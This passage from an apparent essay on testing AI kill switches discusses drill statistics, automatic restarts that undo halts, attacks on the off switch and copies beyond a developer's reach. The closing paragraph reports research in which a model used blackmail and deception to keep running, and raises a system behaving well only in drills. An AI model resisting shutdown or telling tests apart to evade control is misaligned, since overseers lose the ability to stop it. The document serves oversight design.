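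The calculation also assumes that the drills are independent and resemble the emergency. If one order stops 300 agents, that counts as one drill, because a fault in the order would have affected them all. Past successes count for less once something changes, as Cloudflare found with its kill switch. After a major change, such as a new cloud provider, a cautious developer would restart the count.

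This is a reason to value drills by the faults they expose. Staff learn what to repair from a failed drill, while a twelfth success in a row only lowers the highest plausible failure rate from 24% to 22%.

### Objections and replies

The Indian Express (2026) reported that most experts consider AI kill switches impractical, but it cited no survey. The specific objections are more informative than the claim that most experts agree.

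Automatic recovery can undo a halt in AI training, as it can in ordinary internet services. *MoFa* (2025) explains that the training software detects crashed processes, while Kubernetes, a widely used program that decides which machines run what, detects broken machines and jobs that end abnormally. The system then isolates the fault and resumes training from the last saved copy. If staff just kill the processes, the system may treat the halt as a crash and restart training.

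Staff should therefore remove the job from the list of things that ought to be running, then wait longer than the slowest recovery takes. A restart at Meta's scale can take ten minutes, so a check after two minutes could miss it. The problem may grow. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), which classified 156 serious incidents in services that run AI models for customers, recommends more automatic failover and self-repair. A drill is the easiest way to discover a forgotten recovery program, so the objection is a reason to hold drills.

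The complaint that small tests miss shared faults is harder to answer. A small test might well have missed the overload that prolonged Amazon's outage of October 2025. A developer can test the delivery of a halt order separately, by sending every machine a practice order that it acknowledges without stopping. A missing acknowledgement would reveal a region that the order never reached. But only the full exercise would show what happens when every machine stops, or when they all restart and load their settings from the same database.

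The full exercise should be rare mainly because customers depend on AI. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Gary Barlet of Illumio warned that the sudden loss of a model could disrupt customers' work overnight. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security thought large companies could afford to use several models, and the article notes that smaller ones are more likely to depend on the same few. Both men's employers sell security products, but their point is hard to dispute.

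On the other hand, AI services already fail without warning, as the 156 incidents show, so customers need a fallback anyway. A ten-minute halt at an announced time tests that fallback much more gently than the withdrawal of Fable 5 did. A developer could also borrow Google's rule on exemptions and give customers who admit to having no fallback a time-limited exemption while they build one. Every exemption leaves some machines running, though, so the developer would have to test the off switch on those machines another way.

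Many customers can't yet stop their own agents either. In a Kiteworks survey cited by ITPro, 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks, which sells data-security software and so benefits from alarming results, had predicted 60%. Even so, some of these organisations probably have no working switch, rather than one they never tested.

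Attackers could also target the off switch itself. The Indian Express mentions the fear that hackers could take control of one and shut a system down. At Anthropic's current revenue, such an attack would cost the company about $9.2 million an hour. Attackers might also want to disable the switch so that nobody could stop a system that was doing harm. The two threats call for opposite precautions. Requiring three executives to approve every halt makes a malicious halt less likely, but it also lets one stolen password or unanswered phone block a legitimate one.

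A reasonable compromise would let any of a few people on duty stop a single cluster alone, but require two of them to agree before stopping a model everywhere. To test both threats, the organisers of a drill could send a forged order that the system should reject, and then a genuine one while one of the approvers is unreachable. They would also have to make sure staff don't dismiss a real order as another exercise.

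If someone has downloaded or stolen a model's weights, the developer's order to halt cannot stop that copy. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI also runs on phones, laptops and office networks, and that "you'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down." The Indian Express reports a proposal to build off switches into chips, but redesigning chips could take years.

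No drill will fix this, and a developer should not claim that a successful one covers copies it doesn't control. But most of the software Wilson describes is different from the few very large models that developers run on their own or rented machines. For those models, a drill can at least show whether the developer's list of copies is complete. OpenAI's list was incomplete in July 2026.

Finally, a capable AI system might recognise a drill or resist a real halt. The Indian Express notes that in research Anthropic published in 2025, its top model at the time was willing to use blackmail and deception when its continued operation was threatened. That is another reason to prefer controls that work without the system's cooperation, which drills can test well. But a system that can tell a drill from an emergency might obey only in the drill, so 300 obedient responses would support the 1% figure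 only for drills.
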